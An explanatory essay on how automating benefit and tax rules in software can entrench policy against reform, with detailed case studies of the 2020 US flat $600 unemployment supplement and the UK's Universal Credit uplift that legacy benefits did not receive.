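# How automating bureaucratic rules can freeze institutions against reform

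## How rules become software, and what it means for reform to be frozen

Modern governments collect taxes, pay benefits and issue permits largely through software, which applies rules to facts about a person or firm and produces a bill, a payment or a refusal. A legal or administrative rule written into such software is an *encoded rule*. Software that works out who qualifies for a benefit and how much they receive is an *eligibility system*. Once a rule is in code, reforming it means changing the program as well as the law. If changing the program is slow or expensive, the old rule can stay in operation after a legislature has voted to replace it, or ministers may drop the reform before it reaches a vote. Such an effect is called *status-quo entrenchment*, a rise in the cost or difficulty of changing existing arrangements, whether or not anyone intends it.

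Software is also a convenient excuse, so how often it actually blocks reform is an open question. AI makes the question more pressing. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could make old programs far cheaper to rewrite. They could also take over casework from officials. That prospect connects this public administration problem to *gradual disempowerment*, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover.

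### From statute to payment

Suppose a parliament creates a heating allowance: every household with an income below €1,600 a month gets €50 a month. Writing *y* for monthly income, the amount *A* is

*A* = 50 if *y* < 1,600, and *A* = 0 otherwise.

The legal text leaves the meaning of "household" and "income" open, so the ministry writes a policy manual that settles whether a lodger belongs to the household, whether a student loan counts as income, and how to treat pay that varies (for example, by averaging the last three months). An analyst turns the manual into a specification: which inputs the program needs, in what order it uses them, how it rounds, and what happens when an income figure is missing. Programmers then write the program. It uses earnings data from the tax office and a list of residents from the population register, both of which arrive in formats and on schedules that other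 bodies chose for their own purposes. Testers run made-up households through the program, including one with an income of €1,599.99, one with exactly €1,600, and one in which an adult child moves out mid-month. The last step is to write the letters to the public, which give the amount or the reason for refusal and explain how to appeal.

At each of these steps, people make choices that parliament never considered. *Rules, Computation and Politics* examines such choices in French housing benefit. The researchers had no access to the source code that calculates the benefit, so they built their own version and met the civil servants who write the housing law. They found three kinds of small, unnoticed choices by developers: imprecision, simplification, and choices that hid part of the rule from view. They also found that nobody in the administration had an overview of the whole area of law,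 and that staff treated errors in the published legal texts as normal. Written law can leave such choices open until a case comes up, but the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that law in the form of code settles them in advance.

Even a modest benefit takes some work to encode carefully. In *Catala* (2021), the designers of a programming language for legal texts encoded the French family benefit in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. In doing so, they found a subtlety in the rules that an existing public simulator had missed.

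Governments sometimes try to write the law and the program together. Sanders (2015), in *Making law in a digital world*, described how British government lawyers did this for Universal Credit, which merged six benefits and tax credits for people of working age. The lawyers asked the colleagues who were designing the new service what they liked in a statute. They liked formulae, tables and steps, and they disliked cross-references and phrases such as "subject to". The lawyers then joined the developers' short cycles of work, and the main regulations came to just over a hundred pages, against several textbooks' worth for the old benefits. (A reader, Gareth Morgan, replied under the article that the regulations contain "subject to" 56 times and "for the purposes of" 96 times.)

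The software still blocked some claims that the law allowed. According to an article in the Law Gazette, the online system would not process a claim until the applicant gave a national insurance number, although the regulations let a person qualify before receiving one. The law also lets prisoners near release and young people about to leave care claim up to a month early, but the system does not accept advance claims, Ekklesia reported, citing research by the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity.

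### One allowance, two amendments

Suppose parliament amends the heating allowance twice. It first raises the rate from €50 to €55. This is a *parameter change*, a reform that only alters a stored value, such as a rate or threshold. A year later it adds €20 a month for households in poorly insulated homes, but no public body has a record of which homes those are. This is a *structural change*, a reform that needs new program logic, new data or new links between systems.

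| Step | Raise the rate to €55 | Add €20 for poorly insulated homes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | One figure and a start date | A definition of "poorly insulated", a body to certify it, a power to collect the data |
| Policy manual | One figure | Rules on evidence, on how long a certificate lasts, on tenants whose landlords refuse an inspection |
| Specification | Nothing, if the rate is already a stored value | New inputs, a new branch, a rule for claims that await a certificate |
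| Program | One value, with the old one kept for backdated claims | New logic and new screens for staff and applicants |
| Data | Nothing | A new record attached to the dwelling, a link to the inspectors' system, a survey of current claimants' homes |
| Tests | New expected amounts | New cases, and a rerun of all the old ones |
| Letters | One figure | A new question on the form, new grounds for refusal and appeal |

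If a contractor runs the system, each amendment also needs a *change request*, a formal and usually priced order to alter it.

How hard a change is to program has little to do with its political importance. Parliament could halve the allowance with a parameter change, while a small concession to a few thousand tenants might take two years of structural work. A minister cannot tell from the bill alone which kind of change it contains. If programmers typed the number 50 into a dozen places in the code instead of storing it once, even a new rate requires them to find and change every copy. The Dutch government makes much the same distinction between parameter and structural changes when it judges how soon its computers can carry out tax measures.

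French benefits supply real examples of both kinds. The family benefit depends partly on a coefficient that the government updates every year for inflation, which is a parameter change. *Catala* recounts that every family received the benefit without an income cap until 2015, when a reform lowered it for wealthy households, so the calculation had to take household income into account. Changing housing benefit was harder. France had long calculated it from income two years old, the latest figure on people's tax returns, even though the authorities were already receiving monthly income figures for social contributions and for tax withheld at source. *Real-time housing support*, from the French policy research institute IPP, describes a reform in force since 1 January 2021 that moved the benefit towards this newer information. The data already existed, but it had to be connected to the benefit.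 The invented insulation supplement would be harder still to introduce, since someone would first have to inspect the homes.

### The same reform on paper

A paper bureaucracy would handle the new rate by printing a new table. For the insulation supplement, the ministry would send its offices a circular telling them to ask applicants about their walls and windows from 1 March, and to add €20 where the home seems poorly insulated. The scheme could start after a morning's training, without a register or a new system, because clerks would decide whatever the circular left open using *discretion*, an official's authority to choose between permissible outcomes in a case.

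It would start unevenly. One clerk would demand a surveyor's report, another would take the applicant's word, and a third, who thinks the supplement is a waste of money, might never ask about it. Complaints about such officials are a large part of why governments automated. Raso and Adelmant (2024), in *Bureaucracy*, describe how critics caricature front-line staff as capricious and resistant to change, and how governments then adopt software that applies criteria consistently. India's digital identity scheme, Aadhaar, was promoted as a way to cut out the local middlemen who stood between people and their benefits. Automation was supposed to make reform easier by removing the clerk who could quietly ignore it.

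The same step removes the clerk who could carry out a reform before the program is ready. Universal Credit payments depend on wage data that employers send to the tax office, so welfare agency staff cannot correct errors in the data, as Raso and Adelmant point out. Staff are then left with the *workaround*, a manual step that produces the correct result when the software does not. The National Audit Office's *Managing the risks of legacy ICT to public service delivery* (2013), a study of four services by the UK's public spending auditor, lists typical workarounds, such as doing calculations on spreadsheets, retyping data from one system into another, and checking for errors by hand. When British pensioners applied online, staff had to retype their applications into the main pension system. A workaround can get a reform started early, but it takes labour for every case and seems unlikely to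 serve millions of people for long.

### Legacy systems

How much work an amendment takes depends heavily on the state of the program. A *legacy system* is an old computer system that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change or replace. The French tax authority uses one to work out what each taxpayer owes under about 3,500 pages of tax law. The system relies on the authority's own programming language, M, and a compiler (the tool that turns code into a runnable program) from 1990. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes the system as fragile and hard to maintain. Researchers had to reverse-engineer the language before they could help to modernise the system.

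The National Audit Office describes how systems get into this state. Staff who know the old language retire. Documentation was thin to begin with, so only the original supplier can support the program, and that supplier faces little competition. To add functions without touching the core, departments build new software around it, and every extra connection makes the next change slower. Changes to the British pension system took up to 18 months from planning to deployment, but the auditors added that the delay could come from funding limits and how much change the organisation could absorb, as well as the technology.

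Governments depend heavily on legacy systems. In 2011–12 at least £480 billion of UK central government revenue relied on them to some extent, 94 per cent of the revenue that auditors examined. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) put legacy technology at 28 per cent of public IT estates, according to Government Transformation's *Government's digital deficit revealed*. That figure can only be rough, since the same review found that no comprehensive picture of legacy IT exists, as Think Digital Partners' *Public sector reform will stall without legacy IT overhaul* (2026) notes. The US federal government spends over $100 billion a year on IT, about 80 per cent of it on running and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) identified 11 of the most critical legacy systems and found that the agencies responsible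 for eight of them had no fully documented plan to modernise them.

These totals are weak evidence that software freezes policy. Any large organisation spends heavily on keeping its systems running, and an old system can still work well. Britain's VAT system dates from 1973 and its pension system from 1987. The National Audit Office judged that their departments had adapted both successfully, and in 2011–12 they averaged 0.3 and 0.1 major faults a month respectively. PROMOD, which the Office of Fair Trading used to license consumer lenders, went live only in 2007, yet it averaged four major faults a month and the auditors already classed it as a legacy system. A program's age therefore seems a poorer guide to whether it will delay a reform than its documentation, the skill of its staff and steady investment.

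### Where the idea comes from

The suspicion that computers preserve institutions is older than most of these complaints. Its best-known version is in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. *Computers as conservative technologies* (Stalder, 1999) transcribes a passage in which he argued that growth and complexity after the Second World War might have forced political innovation on the United States. Instead, he wrote, the computer arrived "just in time" to save the existing structures, and even "to entrench and stabilize" them. For example, he suggested that without computers to keep the existing welfare system going, someone might have thought of replacing much of it with a negative income tax, under which the tax office pays people whose income falls below a set level.

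Weizenbaum described the mechanism more concretely in an interview with ben-Aaron (1985), *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*. Around 1960 he had helped design a computer system for the Bank of America, when banks faced a growing population and a flood of cheques. If they had not been able to buy computers, he said, they might have had to decentralise or split into regions, which he called a "social invention" in place of a technical one. None of this occurred to him while he was building the system, which he remembered as great fun. His argument rests on a guess about what the banks would have done without computers, and there is no set of large banks without them to check it against.

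Kenneth Kraemer and John Leslie King, who had studied computing in organisations for some 35 years, concluded in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* (2003) that information technology mostly reinforces existing arrangements in government, because the people in charge decide how to use it. They were disputing the popular claim that it drives reform. In American cities, computing strengthened whoever already governed, whether a professional manager or a strong mayor. Middle managers who controlled the technology tended to use it to increase their own numbers, while top managers who controlled it tended to cut middle management. In the 1970s federal and local agencies spent heavily on shared information systems meant to join up social services, but the effort collapsed because the local agencies saw no benefit for themselves.

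They acknowledged that their evidence was mainly American and that much of it predated the 1990s. They also found cases in which computers helped reform, such as centralised budgeting, where people already expected the change. They saw nothing scandalous in the general pattern, because managers know hierarchical organisation well and it handles complicated work reliably.

Weizenbaum argues that computers relieve the pressure that would otherwise have produced a reform, and the managers in Kraemer and King's studies never wanted one. Both effects could persist even if the software were easy to rewrite. A rule is frozen in the narrower sense only when people with authority want to change it and cannot because of the program.

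### Three tests for a frozen rule

A reform that stalls in a computerised office may have stalled for want of money, votes or interest. Three tests help to establish whether the software was the obstacle:

- Did decision-makers want the change?
- Did anyone name software as the obstacle at the time?
- Did a comparable but better built or less automated system change faster?

If ministers were lukewarm, Kraemer and King's explanation covers the case and the code hardly matters. Raso and Adelmant observe that shifting blame is an old bureaucratic habit, and that digital systems give officials technicians, databases and programs to blame as well. A warning about the software is therefore stronger evidence if it came before the decision, with dates and costs, than if it came afterward as an excuse. Even an early warning could be a pretext, so it helps most to compare the case with a similar benefit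 run on a better system under the same government. If that benefit changed in weeks, the software is a likely cause of the delay, but if both were equally slow, it probably is not. Such comparisons are never clean, since two agencies also differ in budget, staff and clientele.

PROMOD, the Office of Fair Trading's licensing software, blocked some reforms, and uncertainty about the office's future kept anyone from fixing it. In April 2010 the office commissioned a review of its own efficiency, which recommended redesigning how it processed licences. The office made most of the recommended changes, so it evidently wanted them, but it left out some that PROMOD could not support. The National Audit Office named the software as the constraint in 2013, while it was still in use. By contrast, the agency that pays pharmacists for National Health Service prescriptions had replaced its own old system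 in 2007 with one that could take electronic prescriptions as well as scanned paper ones. The Office of Fair Trading held back from a similar investment because the government had proposed in December 2010 to move credit regulation elsewhere, and the office might soon have lost any new system.

Whether a freeze does harm depends on the rule. If an encoded rule underpays people, they lose money every month that reform is delayed. But delay protects people when the rule guarantees a payment that a new minister wants to withdraw, and it may give parliament or a court time to act.

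Software can also make a rule easier to change. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, gives the example of a tool that US immigration officers use to assess whether to detain or release someone. The agency removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. One study estimated that this cut releases by half. The agency made the change by reconfiguring the system, without the public notice and comment that US law usually requires for a binding rule. With a paper process, it would have had to instruct every officer, and some might have objected.

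## United States, 2020: why every unemployed worker got the same $600

In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Every recipient got the same sum regardless of their previous wage, and most became eligible for more than they had earned at work. The Democrats' lead negotiator had first asked for a benefit that replaced each worker's own wage, but the Labor Department said the states, which pay the benefits, could not administer it.

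The federal government oversees unemployment insurance and funds its administration, but each state sets its own benefits and runs its own eligibility system. Most states pay roughly half of a worker's previous earnings, up to a weekly maximum that ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $823 in Massachusetts. A federal supplement therefore has to work in some fifty separate systems. Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020) reports that more than half the states relied on decades-old mainframes and COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Administrative Failures Plague State Unemployment Insurance Programs* puts the number at only twelve. It also reports that in 2017 nearly four in five state agencies rated their own IT as "barely functional" or in need of improvement, and that before the pandemic Colorado had one programmer to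 maintain its system.

### How Congress settled on $600

In remarks published in July, Senator Ron Wyden, who negotiated for the Democrats, said he first proposed "basic wage replacement", but Labor Secretary Eugene Scalia replied that the states could not administer it and for days refused to discuss alternatives (Senate Finance Committee, 2020). Wyden did not dispute that the states were stuck with old technology. He proposed a flat $600 instead, which, added to a typical state payment, came to about the average wage. Some workers would therefore get more than they had lost and others less. Scalia (2020) also called the rigidity of state systems "a principal reason" for the flat rate when he testified to the committee in June.

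Some Republicans wanted to keep the $600 but stop anyone from receiving more than their old wage. Senator Ben Sasse offered an amendment to do this on 25 March. It needed 60 votes and failed 48 to 48 (Congressional Record, 2020), and the Senate then passed the whole relief bill, the CARES Act, 96 to 0. *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020), a June briefing from the Senate Republican Policy Committee, reports that states had said they would need six to eight months to set up their systems for such a cap, but it does not name the states. If that estimate was right, the cap would have been ready only after the supplement had ended. Under U.S. Department of Labor guidance, most states could make 17 weekly payments of the $600, from the week ending 4 April to the week ending 25 July.

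State unemployment systems routinely calculate a different payment for each worker, so Reuters was wrong, taken literally, when it reported at the time that ageing mainframes could not do this. The difficulty was adding a second calculation that also depended on the worker's wage. A flat supplement had a precedent in the $25 a week that Congress added in 2009, which many states had to set up separate payment systems to deliver. Andrew Stettner of The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, told Reuters that the states had probably saved that code and could reuse it for the $600. If he was right, a flat supplement had a head start over every other design.

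### The arithmetic in Nevada

Nevada's benefits are in the middle of the national range. The state pays 52 per cent of previous weekly earnings, up to $469. Writing *w* for weekly earnings, the total benefit *B* with the supplement was

*B* = min(0.52 × *w*, 469) + 600,

where "min" means the smaller of the two figures. A worker who had earned $500 a week got 260 + 600 = $860, or 172 per cent of the old wage. One who had earned $1,500 hit the cap and got 469 + 600 = $1,069, or 71 per cent. Anyone in Nevada who had earned less than $1,069 a week qualified for more than their former pay.

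Sasse's amendment would have paid the smaller of *B* and *w*. The first worker would have received $500 and the second still $1,069. In principle, the cap takes one more line of code, and for ordinary employees it uses a figure that the state already needs to calculate its own benefit. But states would also have had to test the change, rewrite their letters and handle the appeals while their staff struggled with a record number of claims.

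### Why most workers got more than their wage

In *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic*, Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020) worked out how many people were in the same position as the $500 worker. They wrote a calculator that applies each state's benefit rules and ran it on the earnings of 64,901 workers from a government household survey. The earnings were from 2018, so they weighted each worker by the probability that someone with the same wage level, state, occupation and industry was unemployed between April and July 2020. As a check, they compared the average state benefit they calculated, $321 a week, with the $308 that states actually paid.

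They found that 76 per cent of eligible workers qualified for more than their lost wages. The median replacement rate, meaning benefits divided by previous earnings, was 145 per cent. Among the lowest-paid fifth it was typically above 200 per cent. State medians ran from 119 per cent in Arizona to 165 per cent in Oklahoma. Counting lost health insurance and other non-wage pay, along with payroll tax, still left 69 per cent of workers ahead. (The Republican briefing gave 68 per cent and a median of 134 per cent, from an earlier draft that used the earnings of people unemployed before the pandemic.)

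Congress had aimed to replace 100 per cent of mean earnings, and it came close. State benefits averaged $378 a week in late 2019, and the $600 supplement raised that to $978, against mean earnings of $1,010 among people who were unemployed in 2019. But most of the people who lost jobs in the pandemic were low-paid, so the mean among the newly unemployed was only $886. Their median earnings were lower still, at $630, because a few high earners raised the mean. In Nevada, a worker who had earned $630 a week received $928 in benefits, or 147 per cent of lost wages.

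The flat sum therefore redistributed a lot of money. Ganong and colleagues estimated that the rise in unemployment would have cut the expected income of a typical worker in the lowest-paid fifth by 9.3 per cent under normal benefits, but that with the $600 this income rose by 19.5 per cent. They took no view on whether this was good policy. Early studies they cite found that the money supported spending, and found no evidence that it was reducing employment overall.

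Their main figures cover the benefits people were entitled to, but many people were paid late. In late July, Bloomberg calculated that more than $100 billion in benefits had yet to reach recipients, after some states took months to change their computer systems. Florida did not start processing claims from self-employed workers, whom the CARES Act had newly covered, until the last week of June. The Bipartisan Policy Center found that New York made such workers apply for regular benefits and be refused first, and that other states told them to ignore automatic messages declaring them ineligible. States that needed these workarounds for a new group of claimants would probably have struggled with a more complicated formula that spring.

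### The second attempt, in July

By July the Trump administration wanted a version of the wage formula that its Labor Secretary had ruled out in March. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin announced a plan to bring benefits to about 70 per cent of lost wages. The Republican proposal of 27 July would have paid a flat $200 at first and moved to the 70 per cent formula by 5 October, with up to two more months for states that needed them.

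The Labor Department had already advised against individual amounts. In a memo to the House Ways and Means Committee, quoted in NPR's *State unemployment agencies could take months to adapt to White House proposal* (2020), it said states would find them "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible" to implement. A department spokesman dated the memo to mid-May, so it cannot have influenced the March vote. The National Association of State Workforce Agencies, which represents the offices that pay the benefits, told lawmakers on 23 July that most states would need 8 to 20 weeks from the day they received federal guidance, and the Republican deadline was then ten weeks away.

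The estimates of 8 to 20 weeks and six to eight months concern different formulas, so the gap between them does not prove that either was wrong. A state that needed 8 to 20 weeks would have been ready between late May and mid-August if it had started when the CARES Act became law on 27 March. But Democratic aides told NPR in July that they knew of no substantial changes in the states that would make the formula easier to introduce. Congress faced much the same obstacle as in March, when it had chosen a flat sum partly for lack of time.

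The supplement lapsed at the end of July because the parties disagreed about how generous it should be. The states' computers were not the cause, since they could already process the $600 payments, which Democrats wanted to continue until the end of the year.

On 8 August President Trump authorised a substitute by memorandum, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). It offered up to $400 a week, partly from the government's disaster relief fund, according to Ogletree, a law firm. The Century Foundation reported that state officials expected to need weeks or months to deliver it. The sum did not depend on anyone's wage, but the payment had separate funding and conditions, so it required more than changing a parameter. In December Congress revived the original supplement at a flat $300, but did not backdate it to cover what the National Governors Association (2020) called the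 "gap" since the summer. Congress also let states pay a flat extra $100 to people who had both wages and self-employment income, the Congressional Research Service noted.

Under Nevada's rule, the main proposals and payments compare as follows, with the share of the old wage in brackets:

| Weekly benefit | Worker who earned $500 | Worker who earned $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| State benefit alone | $260 (52%) | $469 (31%) |
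| With $600, April to July 2020 | $860 (172%) | $1,069 (71%) |
| With $600 and Sasse's cap (rejected) | $500 (100%) | $1,069 (71%) |
| With $200, the first stage of the July proposal (never enacted) | $460 (92%) | $669 (45%) |
| At 70% of wages, the second stage (never enacted) | $350 (70%) | $1,050 (70%) |
| With $300, from late December 2020 | $560 (112%) | $769 (51%) |

Replacing the $600 with the 70 per cent formula would have cut the better-paid worker's weekly benefits by $19 and the low-paid worker's by $510. So the argument about what computers could do was also about who should get the money.

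### Was it the software?

People on both sides named software as the obstacle, some of them against their own interest. The Labor Department advised against individual amounts two months before the White House proposed them, so it was unlikely to be making excuses for the administration. Wyden later defended the $600, but he said he had first asked for wage replacement. Scalia's objection in March is weaker evidence, since an official who wanted a smaller benefit could have used it as a bargaining position. In July, the Democrats had a reason to stress how bad the computers were.

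Some legislators preferred the flat sum. The vote on Sasse's cap split almost entirely along party lines, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed the cap as unfair. Many senators would probably have voted against it even if the computers had been better.

Besides the technology, the Labor Department cited missing earnings data as a problem. It was a small problem for ordinary employees, since states already calculate an applicant's average weekly wage, as the economist Kathryn Edwards pointed out in RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020). But by July nearly half of recipients were in the special pandemic scheme, which covered gig workers and even people whose job offers had fallen through. Many of them had no wage history that was easy to establish, and better software would not have supplied one. Congress could have used a formula for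 employees and a flat sum for everyone else, but that would have treated a driver on a payroll differently from one working through an app.

Edwards also saw a political difficulty with a percentage formula, which would send the most federal money to the states with the lowest benefits. Arizona paid at most $240 a week, so bringing a worker who had earned $1,000 a week up to 70 per cent would have cost the federal government $460. Massachusetts would have paid the same worker about $500, leaving $200 for the federal government. Congress avoided this difficulty by using a flat supplement.

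The states were also short of staff and time. Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist of the Labor Department, said that they lacked the staff to work out each worker's pay, according to Law360's *Scalia Favors Republican Plan To End $600 Extra Jobless Pay*. Federal funding for running unemployment insurance had fallen by 30 per cent after inflation between 1999 and 2019. More than three million people filed claims in one week of March, and senators put together the CARES Act in about five days. With a year's notice, many states could probably have programmed a percentage formula on the same old mainframes, but those systems made the work too slow for the emergency.

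Software was probably the main reason ordinary employees did not get a wage-based supplement in March. It explains less about the rest of the year, when the parties no longer agreed on what they wanted. The evidence would be stronger if a state with a modern system had paid individual amounts, but none did, so there is no comparison like the one Britain's benefit increase that month allows. The old systems did not stop the reform, since Congress set out to raise benefits quickly and passed the increase within days. But the increase took a different form, which gave low-paid workers far more than Wyden's opening offer would have.

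### State systems since 2020

The pandemic persuaded Congress to pay for better computers. In 2021 it set aside $2 billion for modernising unemployment insurance and fighting fraud, but it took back half in a 2023 deal on the federal debt ceiling, according to Route Fifty's *The money's out the door in nationwide unemployment insurance modernization push* (2023). The Labor Department awarded more than $780 million in grants to states, which completed over 225 projects. Nextgov/FCW's *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states* (2025) reports that the department cancelled the remaining grants in May 2025 because they no longer matched its priorities. Michele Evermore, a former official who had worked on the programme, estimated that up to $400 million was still unspent. State agencies later put the cancelled grants at $675 million in more than 30 states and territories, according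 to WPR (2025), but that figure may include money already spent.

A department spokeswoman said the previous administration had squandered the money on "equitable access" projects. About 28 per cent of it had gone to equity, according to Axios' *White House cuts aid for state unemployment systems* (2025). In these grants, equity meant such things as simpler applications, smaller backlogs and faster payment.

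Wisconsin lost $29 million. Its unemployment system dated from the 1970s, and in the first nine months of 2020 it had to handle 8.8 million claims, more than in the previous four years combined. In a February 2026 letter, Governor Evers (2026) asked President Trump to return the money and listed what it would have bought: a website for employers, fraud detection, clearer letters, and identity checks with a better application process. The state needs all of these, but none would obviously make it easier to change how the benefit is calculated.

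New York has since replaced its unemployment insurance system. The old one dated from the 1970s and 1980s, and some functions still needed a key punch. The new one cost about $188 million and had been in progress since at least 2017, according to *NY unemployment recipients brace for delays during system upgrade* (Campbell and Chen, 2026). To move more than five billion records, the state planned to shut the whole system for nine to twelve days from 2 November 2026. About 106,000 people had claimed benefits for the week ending 17 October. The new system is now running, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *New York launches upgraded unemployment insurance system* (2026). Claimants can file on a phone and follow their claim on what the state's labour commissioner calls the "pizza tracker", but a system with both features could still take months to accept a new benefit formula.

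Federal money for running unemployment insurance has continued to decline since the pandemic, according to *2026 Legislative Priorities* (2026) from NASWA, the state agencies' association. NASWA wants recurring IT funds that are separate from the general administrative budget.

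## United Kingdom, 2020 to 2022: one benefit system could be changed and another could not

In March 2020, while Congress was settling on its flat $600, the British government gave everyone on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, about £20 a week more. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rishi Sunak, announced the increase on 20 March. It took effect on 30 March and raised the monthly allowance of a single person aged 25 or over from £323.22 to £409.89. There was no equivalent rise for people on three older benefits: Employment and Support Allowance, for people whose health limits their ability to work; Income Support, for groups such as carers and lone parents; and income-based Jobseeker's Allowance. In *JRF responds to legacy benefits High Court ruling*, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, put the number who missed out at around two million. Each of them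 went without about £1,560 over the 18 months that the increase lasted.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran all four benefits during the same crisis, which makes this the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether software blocks reform. The comparison has a serious flaw, however, because Universal Credit was both the easiest benefit to change and the one ministers most wanted to raise. They wanted to raise it because the DWP had closed the older benefits to almost all new claimants in December 2018, so someone who lost a job in March 2020 nearly always claimed Universal Credit.

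### What the older systems could do

Four people on the older benefits took the government to court in 2021. Kerstin Parker, the deputy director for Universal Credit policy, gave the ministry's defence in *Witness Statement of Kerstin Parker* (Parker, 2021), which the UK's Covid-19 inquiry published in January 2026.

According to Parker, the older systems could safely take new rates once a year, in April, after months of preparation. To pay a new rate from April 2021, staff had to begin programming it in November 2020. When the pandemic arrived, they had already entered the rates for April 2020. They could change rates only on weekends, when no front-line office was using the system.

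The rates also depended on one another. One of the four claimants, a carer, qualified for £112.40 a week in Income Support, but his £67.60 in Carer's Allowance was deducted from it, leaving £44.80. There were many such overlaps. Parker said that one mistake could set off a "domino effect" that the IT team would be unable to predict or correct, and that some people might get the wrong amount or nothing.

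She said that nobody had tested a mid-year rise and that the ministry judged the risk too high, but she did not quite say that a rise was technically impossible. She did not estimate how many weeks it would have taken or how likely it was to fail, and she did not mention any manual alternative, such as a separate payment outside the main systems. The ministry did make other changes to the older benefits that year. For example, from July 2020 it paid two extra weeks of the old benefit to people who moved to Universal Credit. This did not change the benefit rates, and Parker does not explain whether staff did it by hand or through the software.

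The National Audit Office's *The pension service* (2013) had already found that the ministry ran 14 systems on VME, a mainframe operating system owned by Fujitsu, and that 11 of them processed and paid benefits. The ministry had originally built a separate system for each benefit, but because the benefits interact, it had to connect the systems. It then could not modernise one without changing the rest.

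The pension computer system, which the auditors studied most closely, received new software twice a year. Changes required by law came first, then those that served the ministry's strategy, then requests from the staff who used the system. The first two took up most of the available programming hours, so staff worked around the system's limits. For instance, when a long-running case filled its electronic notepad, they printed the notes and kept them on paper to make room for new ones.

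The system was cheap as well as reliable, costing £8.9 million in 2011–12, about 2 per cent of the cost of the pension service. Processing a pension claim had once taken six to eight weeks. Newer software that the ministry began putting on top of the system in 2005 cut this to a phone call of 15 to 20 minutes.

Spending on improvements to the pension system fell from £3.5 million in 2009–10 to a forecast £0.2 million in 2012–13. The auditors saw a similar trend in other DWP systems and attributed it to a policy of spending less on old technology while the ministry built Universal Credit. Some of the rigidity of 2020 therefore resulted from the ministry's decision to invest less in systems it expected to replace, and from delays in replacing them.

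So did the move away from VME. DWP had expected to stop using VME before February 2020, according to its licence agreement with Fujitsu dated 18 February 2020 (DWP, 2020). Instead, it moved the Jobseeker's Allowance system to new infrastructure during the pandemic. DWP Digital's *Completing our VME-R programme replacing ageing infrastructure* (2021) says that managers wondered whether this was the right time for such a risk, but feared that the old infrastructure would not cope with the extra claims. After the move, 3,000 more staff could work on the system.

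So the ministry was willing to take a large technical risk with an older system when it thought it had to. This is only weak evidence that it could have raised the rates, because moving a program to new machines is different from changing what it pays, and doing both at once would have been riskier than doing either alone.

### Why Universal Credit was easier to change

An in-house team built Universal Credit and continued to work on it, releasing changes in small steps. Universal Credit was also a single benefit, so there were fewer links between systems to break. For the £20-a-week increase, the team only had to add £86.67 a month to a handful of stored allowances, and the system then paid everyone automatically.

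Parliament created Universal Credit in 2012, but the ministry did not offer it across the whole country until December 2018. Parker calls the investment in its software "substantial" without giving a figure. A history by the Institute for Government, a think tank, concluded that the project might be recovering after a disastrous start, according to Campaign4Change, a blog by a journalist who follows government IT.

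Even this system limited what ministers could choose. Couling (2025), who was responsible for Universal Credit from 2014 to 2025, says in *Witness Statement of Neil Couling CB, CBE* that ministers first asked whether they could help only people whose income had fallen because of the pandemic. The software could not identify these people, and Couling says the ministry would have had to "invent and code a new version" of it. Everyone on Universal Credit got the £20 instead. He calls this an "unavoidable windfall" for people whose circumstances had not changed. As in the United States, the government paid a flat sum partly because that was what the computers could deliver in time.

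That spring, Couling generally advised ministers to change as little as possible, and only in ways that fitted the system's existing structure. His technical staff were converting a service built around face-to-face appointments into one that worked remotely, while new claims peaked at ten times the normal number. In January 2021 ministers considered replacing the weekly increase with a one-off payment. The switch would have taken 12 to 14 weeks, because it needed changes to Universal Credit as well as a relatively untried payment system designed for something else.

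One rule changed quickly because the software did not have to change. Universal Credit normally assumes that an established self-employed person earns at least a certain amount, known as the minimum income floor, even in a bad month. Couling supported suspending the floor through guidance. Staff would treat self-employed people who were self-isolating as "not gainfully self-employed", so the floor would not apply to them. This was possible because the rule already depended on an official's decision.

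A flaw in how the system counts wages was much harder to fix. Universal Credit counts the pay that arrives in each monthly assessment period. If an employer pays early because payday falls on a weekend, a worker can seem to have earned two months' wages in one period and none in the next. According to press reports collected by the privacy campaign group medConfidential (2020), the ministry fought claimants over this in court until June 2020, when judges found the rule irrational and unlawful. The ministry gave up the case within days.

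Rates were still easy to change in 2021, in both directions. The £20 increase ended in early October. On 27 October Sunak announced a cut in the taper, the rate at which Universal Credit falls as earnings rise. Four weeks later, on 24 November, the amount claimants lost for each extra £1 of net earnings fell from 63p to 55p. The work allowance, the amount that parents and people with limited capability for work can earn before the taper applies, rose by £500 a year.

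The arithmetic does not support Couling's claim that this restored the £20 for practically everyone in work on Universal Credit. A worker with no work allowance gained 8% of monthly net earnings, and so had to earn about £1,083 a month to recover the lost £86.67. A parent gained another £23 or so from the higher allowance but still had to earn roughly £800 a month above the old one to do the same. People without work got nothing back.

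### What the courts decided

The four claimants argued that raising one benefit and not the others discriminated against them, particularly disabled people, who made up a larger share of those on the older benefits. The High Court dismissed their case in February 2022. Mr Justice Swift agreed that the amounts were low and that anyone relying on them would suffer hardship, according to rightsnet (2022), a website for welfare advisers. But he held that ministers were entitled to concentrate on new claimants, who had to adjust to a sudden loss of income. The state of the ministry's computers was not central to his reasoning.

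The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in January 2023. The claimants had permission to argue only that the judge should have considered whether the difference was still justified later in the pandemic. They said the exceptional circumstances had passed by March 2021. Landmark Chambers' *Exclusion of legacy benefits from Covid-19 uplift justified* explains that the court treated this as a matter of opinion on which reasonable people could disagree, and so left it to ministers. Scottish Legal News' *English Court of Appeal rejects challenge of lack of increase* reports that Lady Justice Simler found three parts to the government's rationale: to cushion people who were about to lose their jobs, to do so in a way that "made practical implementation possible", and to send a clear and reassuring message.

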